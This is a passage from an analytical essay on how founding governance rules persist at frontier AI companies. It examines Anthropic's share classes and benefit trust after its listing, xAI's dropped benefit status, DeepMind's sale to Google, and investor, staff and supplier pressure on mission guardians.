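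Class F is a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote however much new stock Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven co-founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.7 billion in all. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. The founders therefore own about a tenth of the company. They have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote. They may also keep some of the votes attached to donated stock, since Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Dario Amodei votes the shares held by two charities.

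A majority of the founders who remain in the holding company must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the public votes 70 to 30 against a proposal while the founders are deadlocked, the founders' share also splits 70 to 30 against it, so the public decides the outcome. A majority is four people at first, but if only three founders remain, two of them could direct half the votes in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

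If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days, the share would lapse and Class A holders would elect the three directors whom the founders had controlled. The trust would still elect the other four.

The board seats show who paid for this arrangement:

| | Trust | Investors' own seat | Other seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full phase-in, as planned in 2023 | 3 | 1 | 1, elected by common stock |
| September 2026 | 4 (one vacant) | 1 | 2, elected by common stock |
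| After the listing | 4 | None | 3, elected by a general vote that the founders control |

The seat created in 2023 to represent investors into the future lasted about three years. Investors agreed to the change, presumably because they wanted the listing and trusted the founders. Buyers of Class A stock had no such seat, and Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company, which exempts it from some rules on independent directors.

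Partners such as Amazon and Google get no votes from their Class N stock, though an unconnected buyer of that stock would generally receive Class A shares. Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to Rijo. However, Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in November 2023 and still had plenty of influence through the computers it supplied.

### A vote for employees

Anthropic employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which pays no dividends and carries no vote for ordinary directors. According to Popular AI, it does carry a vote on specified protections. The AI writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. On this reading, the founders cannot override the trustees alone, so certain disputes can depend on employees who do not share the founders' control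 of the company.

OpenAI's employees had no formal say in the board's decision to fire Sam Altman, but they reversed it by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its staff a vote on some questions, which could settle a similar dispute without anyone resigning. The vote might also make staff pressure harder for trustees to resist, since nobody could call that pressure illegitimate.

The vote's effect depends on whom employees trust. If they think the founders are abandoning the mission, their refusal would protect the trustees. But employees also own stock, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts that people in that position will side with profit. Employees also see the chief executive far more often than they see a trustee. In a sudden conflict, they would probably side with the founders at first, as OpenAI's staff did.

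### Can stockholders still end the trust?

Anthropic planned three ways to change the trust. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the board could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, since after that they would be negotiating with directors they had chosen. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe, and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch".

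Anthropic set the required supermajority to rise as the trust's powers grew, because it expected that by then it would have more experience with the design and more at stake. The increase followed a schedule that lawyers wrote in 2023, so it would have happened even if nobody had come to rely on the trust.

By late 2025, the failsafe reportedly required either 85% of the voting stock or agreement within all three of these groups: 75% of the founders' shares, half of the preferred stock from the 2021 round, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. (Preferred stock carries special rights, and venture investors usually hold it.) The three-group route gave the founders a veto if they voted together. The 85% route had no separate requirement for founders' shares, but holders of more than 15% of the votes could block it.

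It is less clear where this override was written down. It was not in the September 2026 charter. That charter had a clause for converting the trust's stock, but using it required the trust's consent. The designers had written that the charter, the trust agreement and the related contracts all used one set of amendment procedures. The override may therefore have been in the trust agreement, with its thresholds taken from another document, or Anthropic may have moved it.

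In 2024 the charter had also required approval from 75% of the board and a supermajority of stockholders to amend the terms of the trust's stock. On a board of five or seven, two dissenting directors could have blocked a change. But *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* pointed out that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably came from the trust agreement, which outsiders had not seen. If that agreement let stockholders dismiss the trustees, the charter's protection would be of little use.

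It is uncertain whether the 85% threshold survived the listing. The group-by-group alternative is very unlikely to have survived unchanged, because it referred to preferred stock, and Anthropic's stock now consists of the five common classes. If the 85% rule did survive and Class F votes count toward it, other shareholders can no longer reach the threshold without the founders, because everyone else has only 49.9% of the general vote. The founders could not reach it alone either. They would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, including their own.

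If the rule instead counts only Class A shares, the founders have a larger share of the vote than their roughly one-tenth of all stock, because Class N shares cannot vote. With help from employees who own shares, they might well control the 15% or so needed to block a removal. So under either version, outside investors would find it difficult or impossible to end the trust without the founders. In Mowshowitz's reading, too, founders and employees have the power to overrule the trustees. Before the listing, outside investors held at least some of the power to end the trust, but that power now seems to have passed to insiders.

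Anthropic kept most of these terms secret for years. It had published neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement that may have bound the trustees in their choice of directors. In early October 2026, loops urged Anthropic to publish both at once, and thought it might do so during the listing process. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still called the trust's terms undisclosed on 22 October, four days before the filing. It also said the trust could block important decisions, but the public accounts of the charter support a weaker claim. The trust must receive advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and would then have to act through the directors it elects.

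The filing settled some of this, including the founders' voting rights. According to Popular AI, it also ruled out any trustee authority over daily management or strategy. But in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he could not tell from the filing who has the final say on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Anthropic had said it needed a trust for this decision.

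### Is the override a strength or a weakness?

Fried and Reiter, who are otherwise critical of mission guardians, think the kill switch makes Anthropic's version workable. Trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will avoid the kind of fight that Ben & Jerry's directors started in 2021. Fried told Gioino that the guardians will probably back off if investors strongly object to a plan, but that they can still push the company some way towards its mission. Fried and Reiter also like that the trust elects only a majority of the board, whereas OpenAI's Foundation appoints all of it.

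They think the arrangement has a drawback. Managers and investors have to win over another group before they can act, which Fried said "can throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. He would want to see the arrangement work for ten or fifteen years before expecting other companies to copy it.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* starts from the same fact but reaches nearly the opposite judgement. If enough stockholders can overrule, change or abolish the trust, it may be unable to do anything they dislike. Anthropic had not published the terms or shown any evidence to the contrary. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Fried and Reiter want guardians who give way under strong pressure from investors, and the critic fears that the trust will do so. They disagree about whether too much interference or too little is the worse mistake.

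Fried and Reiter's praise of the kill switch leaves out a drawback that matters for persistence. Trustees who back off whenever investors might dismiss them are more likely to keep their positions, but less likely to change what the company does. The threat of dismissal would help the trust survive in form while weakening its function, and outsiders would see nothing happen because nobody would need to carry out the threat.

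Their argument, published in May 2026, also came before the founders' share, and it depends on investors being able to use the switch. If that now requires the founders' votes, trustees have less to fear from a hedge fund that wants faster growth and more to fear from Dario Amodei and his co-founders. This makes the trust safer if the founders care about the mission and investors are the danger, but weaker if the chief executive is the person who needs restraining, as OpenAI's directors thought was true at their company.

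The Trust still does not seem powerless. Once Trust-appointed directors fill their four seats, they can outvote the rest of the board, and the board can replace the chief executive. An override would require a large coalition, and the decision would stand until one formed. OpenAI's nonprofit directors faced no override and still gave in within five days, so a formal right to remove guardians may matter less than whether anyone will work under their decisions.

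Other doubts concern the trustees. Frazier calls relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and notes that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either preserve the mission or compromise the trust's independence. Only one of those five remained by October 2026, but the company was consulted before each successor took office. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its membership supports this view. In 2023 it included Paul Christiano, who ran an AI alignment research group, but the four trustees in October 2026 were a health charity's chief executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. A chief executive may find them harder to dominate than a group of AI researchers, but they are less able to judge a model's dangers for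 themselves.

Anthropic's mission provides few standards to measure the company against, and experts interviewed by the Associated Press said that the structure leaves Anthropic wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. There are few precedents, since the public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller.

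### A layer for the trust, a juncture for shareholders

The creation of the trust between 2021 and 2023 fits the definition of a critical juncture fairly well. The founders had a workable alternative, because investors would have funded an ordinary company. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati later left OpenAI to found their own AI companies, and neither installed mission guardians, possibly because they had seen what happened to OpenAI's. Anthropic's options narrowed after the trust was created, as it gained board seats and became harder to end.

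The trust kept its central right after the listing. It elected four of seven directors before November 2026 and can still elect four, so the old rule has persisted in form. The Class F and Class E shares are layers, new rules added beside the old one that change its effect. They protect the trustees from outside shareholders but expose them to an alliance of founders and staff. Whether the trust is stronger or weaker overall depends on which of those groups it will have to resist.

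The listing looks like a new juncture for control of the shareholder vote. Anthropic had operated for more than five years without giving its leaders extra votes, and it could have listed with one vote per share and kept a seat for investors. The shareholders asked to approve the change could have refused or demanded an expiry date. Now that the founders hold the Class F share, it would be very hard to take it away against their will, and that difficulty is a clear mechanism for keeping the options narrow. A juncture also requires a lasting effect, which is still a forecast because the share has existed for only a few weeks.

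The expiry terms make that forecast more complicated than it would be at Meta, where one founder holds the decisive votes. Anthropic's founders have tied their power to staying at the company, while the trust's power has no end date. If both sets of terms last, the trust will have its greatest influence after most of the people who created it have left.

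## What happens to founding rules when an AI company is bought or merged?

When a single buyer owns all of a company's shares, it casts every shareholder vote, so a rule that needs two thirds of the votes to remove is no harder to remove than any other. A founding rule can survive a sale only if the buyer keeps it voluntarily or someone other than a shareholder can enforce it. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, for example, it agreed by contract to an independent board, but the board's power to enforce the contract turned out to be weak.

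Two large AI developers, xAI and DeepMind, made early commitments about whom their technology should serve and are now parts of bigger companies.

### xAI's benefit status

Elon Musk's X.AI Corp. dates from 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume (2023), Nevada's online business register. In December 2023, The Information reported that it was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation. Its purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. The phrase comes almost word for word from the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*, the state law that gives every benefit corporation the same general purpose.

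The law requires a company like xAI to measure itself against an independent body's standard, but the company's own board prepares the report. The Decoder wrote that an outsider had to assess xAI's compliance every year, which is more than the law requires. Directors owe no duty to the people the company is supposed to benefit, and they need not put the public purpose first unless the company has declared that it will. According to *Elon Musk's xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups Benefiting Humanity*, only a director or a large shareholder could have brought a claim against xAI for neglecting its purpose.

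The law is stricter about ending benefit status. Ending it takes two thirds of the votes in every class and series of shares, including shares that normally carry no vote. The same majority must approve a merger that would end the status, or a sale of nearly all the company's property outside its usual business. Delaware has required only an ordinary majority since 2020. Based on the statutes alone, xAI's benefit status was harder to remove than Anthropic's is now.

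xAI's status as a public benefit corporation lasted at most fourteen months. The company had dropped it by 9 May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its charitable mission. xAI did not announce the change, and in May 2025 Fortune (2025) still described it, along with Anthropic, as an AI company that had chosen to be a public benefit corporation. The change became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from state records.

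Anyone with more than a third of the votes in any one class could have blocked the change. xAI has not published the result of a vote, so outsiders don't know whether any shareholder objected. The timing probably made consent easier to get, because later that month xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion, and under Nevada law each new series of shares would have had its own veto. But the public had no veto, and the investors who would have held the new ones had little reason to defend a limit on their own returns.

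### Two mergers under one controller

xAI no longer had benefit corporation status when it first merged with another company. In March 2025 it bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, for $33 billion in stock, according to Fortune (2026). Musk controlled both companies, and Mercer Capital's *All in the Family* raises questions about how they set the price and how independent their boards were.

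SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then bought xAI on 2 February 2026, paying 0.1433 of its own shares for each xAI share. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion (Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026)), so xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the combined company. Ten months earlier, the merger with X had valued xAI and X together at $125 billion, including their debts. Even if xAI had still been a benefit corporation, its investors would probably have readily given the two-thirds approval.

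The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026) examines Musk's legal duties in the deal. Twelve days before the deal closed, two Nevada companies were formed to carry it out. In Nevada, a controlling shareholder's main duty is to refrain from pressuring directors into a breach of duty that gives the controller a special benefit. If a committee of disinterested directors approves the deal, Nevada law presumes that the controller has done nothing wrong. A Delaware court would often examine both the price and how the parties reached it.

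If the two companies had been publicly traded, the merger would ordinarily have involved an independent committee, outside advisers, a shareholder vote and detailed disclosure. The D&O Diary argues that merging privately postponed this scrutiny until SpaceX listed its shares. Some of that scrutiny came in June 2026, when SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX's listing documents omitted the departure of many of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026). The complaint was about what investors needed to know, and no one had standing to complain that xAI had dropped its public purpose.

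Musk kept control through each of these steps. He was a stockholder, director and officer of both xAI and X before the mergers, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) accounts for both deals as transactions "between entities under common control". SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) put his share of the votes at 84.3% before the listing and about 83.6% after it.

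The Next Web (2026) described SpaceX's dual-class design as more extreme than usual. SpaceX's Class B shares carry an ordinary ten votes each, like Alphabet's and Meta's, but Class B holders also elect a majority of the board by themselves for as long as any Class B shares exist, which is less common. Musk owns more than nine tenths of that class, so he could keep choosing most of the directors even if he lost his majority in the general vote. Anthropic's trust has a similar right to elect directors but does not run the company.

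### DeepMind's bargain with Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million, after DeepMind's talks with Facebook ended. The sale came with conditions, including a degree of independence from Google, according to *Book Review*, which discusses *The Infinity Machine*, a history of the company. The founders also obtained promises of an ethics board and of no military use of their technology.

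Google has never published these terms, so their legal force is hard to judge. In 2019 *1843*, a magazine from the publisher of *The Economist*, reported that Google and DeepMind had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale. It would reportedly give the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. If that is accurate, the promise may have been a real contract, but its main power would begin only once DeepMind had built such a system, and the parties could dispute whether it had. Google also kept the board's membership secret, so outsiders could not tell whether the board was doing anything.

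DeepMind's founders evidently wanted more than this, because they spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on the talks, in which the options included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofits use. The founders reasoned that no single company should control the kind of powerful AI they were working on. Google answered that independence made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind, according to the account quoted in *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of loans to it that year.

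Google called off the talks with DeepMind in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Google could end the talks without a vote or an amendment because it already owned DeepMind.

The decisive legal step was the sale of the shares seven years earlier. Until then, DeepMind's owners could refuse to sell, and the founders had unusual bargaining power because Google was paying mainly for researchers who were free to work elsewhere. After the sale, Google could appoint and dismiss DeepMind's directors. The founders could still threaten to resign, but they would have had to leave behind their technology and Google's computers. The same threat worked for OpenAI's staff in 2023 partly because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs, whereas DeepMind's founders were in dispute with the company's owner.

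Even so, for about nine years DeepMind kept much of the working independence its founders wanted, without the legal structure that would have secured it. Smith, writing for the news site Sifted after a year of excitement about ChatGPT, said it had operated largely independently until recently. At the drone company, by contrast, the safety panel's clause stayed in place after the panel's work had stopped.

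DeepMind's independence ended once Google needed its researchers to compete with OpenAI. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Hassabis became head of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, became chief scientist. No outside body had to agree because this was a reorganisation inside one group of companies. Hassabis was the person best placed to resist the merger, but it put him in charge of a much larger organisation.

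The 2014 promise about military use shows how little formal protection was left. In February 2025, Google dropped from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The principles dated from 2018 and covered all of Google, so the pledge was separate from the 2014 promise. But DeepMind's founders had asked for a limit that would hold regardless of what Google later wanted, and one of them, Hassabis, co-wrote the announcement explaining Google's change of position.

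### The buyer's founding rules

Google's purchase of DeepMind brought it under a lasting founding rule of Google's own, which gives Google's founders more votes per share than the public. When Google listed its shares in 2004, Larry Page and Sergey Brin kept Class B stock with ten votes a share and sold Class A stock, with one vote a share, to the public. Page told buyers that they would have little influence over strategy, and cited newspaper owners such as the New York Times Company as a precedent. In 2014, a few months after buying DeepMind, Google issued a third class with no votes to pay for acquisitions and staff without weakening the founders' control. Alphabet, which became Google's parent in 2015, kept all three classes.

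Page and Brin gave up their management jobs in 2019, but by 2025 they still held just over half of Alphabet's votes with roughly 6% of its stock. They would fall below the bottom row of the earlier table of controllers' stakes, where an owner can afford to refuse almost any offer. Final authority over Google DeepMind therefore rests on the share structure they chose for Google in 2004, six years before DeepMind was founded.

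The share structure also makes it harder to blame outside shareholders for the failure of DeepMind's talks. If Page and Brin had wanted to give the laboratory its independence, other investors could have complained or sued but could not have outvoted them. Alphabet was one of the few listed companies able to make such an expensive concession, and its leaders chose not to.

### Was anything locked in?

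| Step | Whose consent it needed | Who could have blocked it for the sake of the old commitment |
|---|---|---|
| xAI ends its benefit status, by May 2024 | Two thirds of every class of its shares | Investors with over a third of a class |
| xAI's mergers, 2025 and 2026 | Companies that Musk controlled, and their shareholders | No one, since the status had already gone |
| DeepMind's sale, 2014 | DeepMind's owners | The founders, probably, by refusing to join Google |
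| End of the independence talks, 2021 | Google | No one |
| Merger with Google Brain, 2023 | Google | No one, though senior staff could have resigned |

xAI's benefit status is poor evidence against path dependence, because nothing had reinforced it. The public knew about it for less than five months before it ended, and then hardly anyone noticed for over a year that it was gone. If a lender, a customer or a regulator had relied on xAI's annual benefit report, somebody would presumably have asked where the next one was. The theory predicts that a rule with no one depending on it will go as soon as the controlling owner stops wanting it. What the episode does count against is the hope that a two-thirds requirement will protect a mission when the only voters are shareholders.

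DeepMind is harder to classify. On one view, Google's control was entrenched from the first day and did not grow stronger, because DeepMind's founders never had legal independence and Google could have refused to grant it as easily in 2015 as in 2021. But Google did come to have more to lose by letting DeepMind go. In 2014 DeepMind was a small laboratory that had recently attracted another potential buyer. By 2021 Google had spent heavily on it, and since 2023 its staff and models have been so mixed with those of Google Brain that there is no longer a separate DeepMind to release.

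The second view, which treats the sale as a critical juncture, fits better, although it relies on press accounts of private talks. On this view, DeepMind's founders had a real choice, but their alternatives narrowed after the sale, and Google's ownership, money and computers kept them narrow. Path dependence at DeepMind therefore favoured Google.

DeepMind's sale to Google also influenced later events at another company, which is path dependence in the broad sense. Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, responded by helping to found OpenAI the following year, partly as a counterweight to Google. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shares to buy, so its directors could refuse the 2025 bid from Musk's group without asking any shareholder.

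No buyer has yet taken over a leading AI company whose mission guardians had a firm legal veto, so the xAI and DeepMind cases don't show how well such a veto would hold up under a new owner. There may be no such case because guardians who can block a sale prevent the company from being sold.

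## Which features of frontier AI firms weaken persistence?

A frontier AI company, which builds the most capable models, needs outside money, scarce researchers and huge numbers of computers, and those who provide them can ask for changes to its founding rules in return. A veto over the company's sale protects those rules from a buyer, but does little to protect them from people the company depends on. The rules are also less likely to last because the company grows fast, few rivals copy its unusual rules, and corporate law makes most rules easy to amend.

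### Money that comes with conditions

Investors who bought shares cheaply because of an awkward rule have already been compensated for it. New investors can ask the company to drop the rule before they invest. A company that seldom raises money seldom faces this request. Bebchuk and Roe had such companies in mind when they argued that a firm funded by its own profits could keep an inferior structure.

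In October 2024, OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion that year and a loss of about $5 billion, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The $6.6 billion it raised that month was a record for venture capital, but would have covered only about sixteen months of such losses. OpenAI told the new investors that it would become a more traditional for-profit company within two years. If it didn't, they could ask for their money back, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). That December, OpenAI said in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2024) that investors now needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

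In the next funding round, OpenAI stood to receive less money if it restructured late. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out a deal for up to $40 billion in two payments, with $10 billion to come from other investors. The first payment, of $10 billion, was due in April 2025. The second would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or early 2026 in some circumstances, and only $10 billion otherwise. A waterfall sets the order in which a company's owners get paid and how much each receives. Missing the deadline could therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion, although Fortune (2025) reported that it could have looked for other investors to fill the gap.

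SoftBank's published condition concerned profits and did not mention who appoints the directors. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and removed the profit caps in October. SoftBank still made its final payment of $22.5 billion on 26 December. Other investors contributed $11 billion, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), so the round was $1 billion larger than planned. Some investors may also have wanted the nonprofit gone, but enough were willing to invest with it still in control.

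In December 2023, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita predicted that OpenAI's need for cash would defeat its governance arrangements. He warned, in a passage Fried and Reiter quote, that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". OpenAI's later history supports his prediction on the profit caps, but less clearly on control.

Gad Weiss, another legal scholar whom Fried and Reiter cite, is concerned with staged financing, in which investors promise a large sum but pay it in instalments. They can use the unpaid part to press a company to give safety a lower priority. Suppose investors promise the imaginary drone company $100 million, pay $20 million at once, and will pay the rest when it has three models on sale. If the safety panel rejects the third model, the company may run out of money before it can design another. So the managers will plead with the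 panel even if no investor mentions it, and the clause in the charter will stay the same.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI also came in stages. In February 2026 it promised $50 billion, with $15 billion to be paid by the end of March. According to GeekWire, which examined the filings, Amazon would have to pay the other $35 billion if OpenAI listed on the stock market or met an undisclosed milestone. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to list, whatever its directors thought about the timing.

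But Amazon had paid in full by August, although neither event had happened. It paid after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April, which allowed Amazon to sell OpenAI cloud computing, according to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* report. Amazon seems to have cared more about gaining a customer for its data centres than about OpenAI's governance. Staged payments give investors leverage, but investors may use it for goals other than governance.

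The need for money also weakens a rule much less when investors are competing to get in, because a funding round reopens the terms for both sides and the side that needs the deal less gains from it. In late October 2026, Mowshowitz calculated from Anthropic's filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It owed about $70.7 billion in contract payments due in the twelve months after September, so its cash would have covered nearly two years of payments at that rate. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic then sold shares that brought in about $117 billion after costs. In that sale, investors gave up their board seat and accepted a permanent minority of the general vote.

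Anthropic may not keep this advantage, since its commitments over a longer period come to roughly $900 billion. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at more than $665 billion, over thirteen times its annualised revenue of $50 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and was raising another $11 billion by November. As far as is publicly known, the OpenAI Foundation kept its right to appoint directors through both rounds, but whether it keeps that right will come up again with a new group of investors in the listing planned for 2027.

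A company could take out a loan that penalizes it for abandoning a rule. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes "FLY paper", a proposal by the law professors Dana Brakman Reiser and Steven Dean for a cheap loan that turns into shares if the founders give up the mission. Suppose the drone company takes out a small loan that would convert into a tenth of its shares if it abolished the panel. Abolition would raise the company's value by 5%, but the existing owners would keep only 90% of it, leaving them with 94.5% of what they had. Unlike legal fees, this loss grows with the company's value, from about $55 million at a company worth $1 billion to $5.5 billion at one worth $100 billion.

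According to the chapter, even an ordinary start-up probably could not find enough lenders who will accept a low return for the sake of the mission. A company that needs $122 billion in one round could not raise most of it this way.

### Staff who can leave and want to sell

Even founders who worry about investors often pay employees in shares, which makes those employees investors too. *Amoral Drift* explains that AI companies do this because good researchers are expensive, young companies lack the cash to pay them, and banks rarely lend to start-ups. Employees who receive only a salary usually prefer a cautious employer, because a failed gamble can lead to layoffs. Shares let employees gain if a gamble succeeds, and skilled AI developers have little to fear from layoffs because other companies will hire them. Shares therefore turn employees into superstakeholders, who want profit and can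 stop the company from working.

This undermines a founding rule's legitimacy and makes it harder to use. A guardian who slows the company down now takes money from the people whose cooperation the decision requires.

Employees of a private company can turn shares into money only when someone arranges a sale, and the buyers are usually outside investors. OpenAI's valuation rose by about 176% in the year before its employees' share sale of February 2024, not by nearly 300% as the chapter says. Ignoring any new shares issued, a holding worth $1 million at the start of that year would have been worth about $2.8 million by the end of it, and about $17 million by October 2025, when employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Anything that frightens outside buyers during such a sale directly costs employees money, so the timing of the board's action in November 2023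 was very unfortunate for the directors.

Competition for researchers has since made the threat to leave more credible. In June 2025 Altman said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Barret Zoph, a research vice-president, left OpenAI in September 2024, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, and returned to OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI's staff needed an emergency offer from Microsoft in 2023, but a researcher in their position would now probably have several offers already.

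A buyer can also hire a company's staff instead of acquiring the company, and a guardian's veto over a sale does little to prevent this. In March 2024 Microsoft recruited most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its chief executive, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and paid Inflection a reported $650 million, mostly to license its technology. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, and the deal required no change to that status. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion in a similar deal for the leaders and technology of Windsurf, a coding start-up.

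The people who know why a rule exists may be among the first to leave. By October 2024 only two of OpenAI's 11 founders remained, not counting Greg Brockman, who was on leave, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain*. According to Axios, the move towards a product-focused company had probably contributed to the loss of long-serving staff. If so, mobility and drift reinforced each other, because employees who disliked the change resigned and left fewer people to oppose the next one.

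There are several objections to the superstakeholder argument. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders were still there when it listed, although they could have found work anywhere, so mobility does not always cause a company to lose its founding generation. Employees who are already wealthy may also feel freer to object to a bad decision. And one revolt cannot show whether staff would defend their shares against a board that had explained its reasons. The argument does establish that employees, unlike most small shareholders, have both a motive and the means to defeat a guardian.

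*Amoral Drift* suggests giving staff more shares if the company meets safety targets and fewer if it has accidents, so that they could lose shares by weakening a safety rule. But the scheme depends on measuring safety, and the chapter cites research on similar schemes for environmental and social goals, in which executives nearly always met their targets. Such awards also usually pay out after three years, while a researcher's work might cause harm much later. Waiting ten or twenty years to pay would solve that problem, but staff would leave for rivals that paid sooner.

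### Suppliers who own shares

Anthropic's listing gave its suppliers a larger stake in the company. Alongside the public offering, it sold $26 billion of stock privately to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Zinner notes that five of the seven already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom's position is especially complicated because it supplies equipment to Anthropic, has offered to lend it money for the rent, and now owns about $1 billion of its stock.

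These buyers received Class N shares, which carry no general vote. After the sale, Amazon held 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%. Rijo had reported a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, which presumably applies to a narrower measure than all the stock. Founders who withhold votes from their suppliers protect the company from pressure through shareholder meetings, but suppliers can still apply pressure in other ways.

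A supplier that owns shares in an AI developer can also have more to lose from caution than an ordinary shareholder does, because it profits from its sales to the developer as well. Suppose a chip company sells a developer $10 billion of equipment a year and keeps half of that as profit. If the developer's guardians order a pause that halves its purchases for a year, the chip company loses $2.5 billion of profit, even if the developer's share price does not move.

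Microsoft's history with OpenAI shows that suppliers do use their contracts as leverage. Until October 2025, Microsoft had the right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI could not develop products jointly with other companies. To loosen these terms, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to GeekWire. The *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft later considered legal action over OpenAI's agreement with Amazon. These disputes were about business, and the only time a supplier visibly helped defeat a decision by mission guardians was in November 2023. Microsoft did so by offering jobs and did not have to cut off OpenAI's computing.

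At Anthropic, too, Zinner finds no public evidence that a supplier has used its contractual rights to influence the trust or the board. The contracts let suppliers decide when Anthropic can draw on some financing, tie certain payments to deliveries, and specify what happens if Anthropic fails to pay rent.

Having several suppliers gives each of them less power over an AI company. In 2023 OpenAI depended almost entirely on Microsoft for computing, but by 2026 it had added $100 billion to an existing $38 billion agreement with Amazon and was designing a chip with Broadcom. Suppliers also depend on their customers, since one that has built data centres for a single enormous customer would suffer if it closed them to that customer. But all the suppliers benefit when AI companies buy more computing, so adding suppliers doesn't change what most of them would want from a guardian.

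### Growth that outruns learning

Founding rules gain strength partly because people learn to work with them and build other arrangements on them, and both take time. The Ben & Jerry's board had two quiet decades for this. Anthropic's trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors only since February 2026, according to Zinner. The company rewrote the rest of its voting structure that November. Nine months is hardly long enough for an insurer to base a premium on the trust's decisions or for a lender to learn what happens when the trustees object.

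Learning may depend more on the number of decisions than on the number of years, which would favour AI companies. A safety committee that reviews a new model every month considers 24 cases in two years, while an older company that launches one product a year would need 24 years to provide as many. But outsiders can learn from these reviews only if the committee publishes them, and the company may change what it builds before the lessons are of much use.

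Fast growth also leaves the people who chose a rule outnumbered by people who did not. The Pólya urn introduced earlier can represent this, with a red ball standing for an employee who joined because of the company's mission. Suppose eight of the first ten balls are red, and the company then hires 90 more people.

In the original urn, the expected share of red balls would stay at 80%, as in a company whose employees recruit people with the same commitments as themselves. If the mix of recruits depends on the labour market instead, and one in five cares about the mission regardless of who already works there, then 18 of the 90 added balls will be red on average. With the original eight, that makes an average of 26 red balls out of 100.

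Comparing this company with one that began with only two red balls shows how much the start still matters.

| How the company chooses 90 newcomers | Expected red share, starting with 8 of 10 | Expected red share, starting with 2 of 10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All resemble existing staff | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Half resemble existing staff, half come from the market | about 39% | 20% | about 19 points |
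| All come from the market | 26% | 20% | 6 points |

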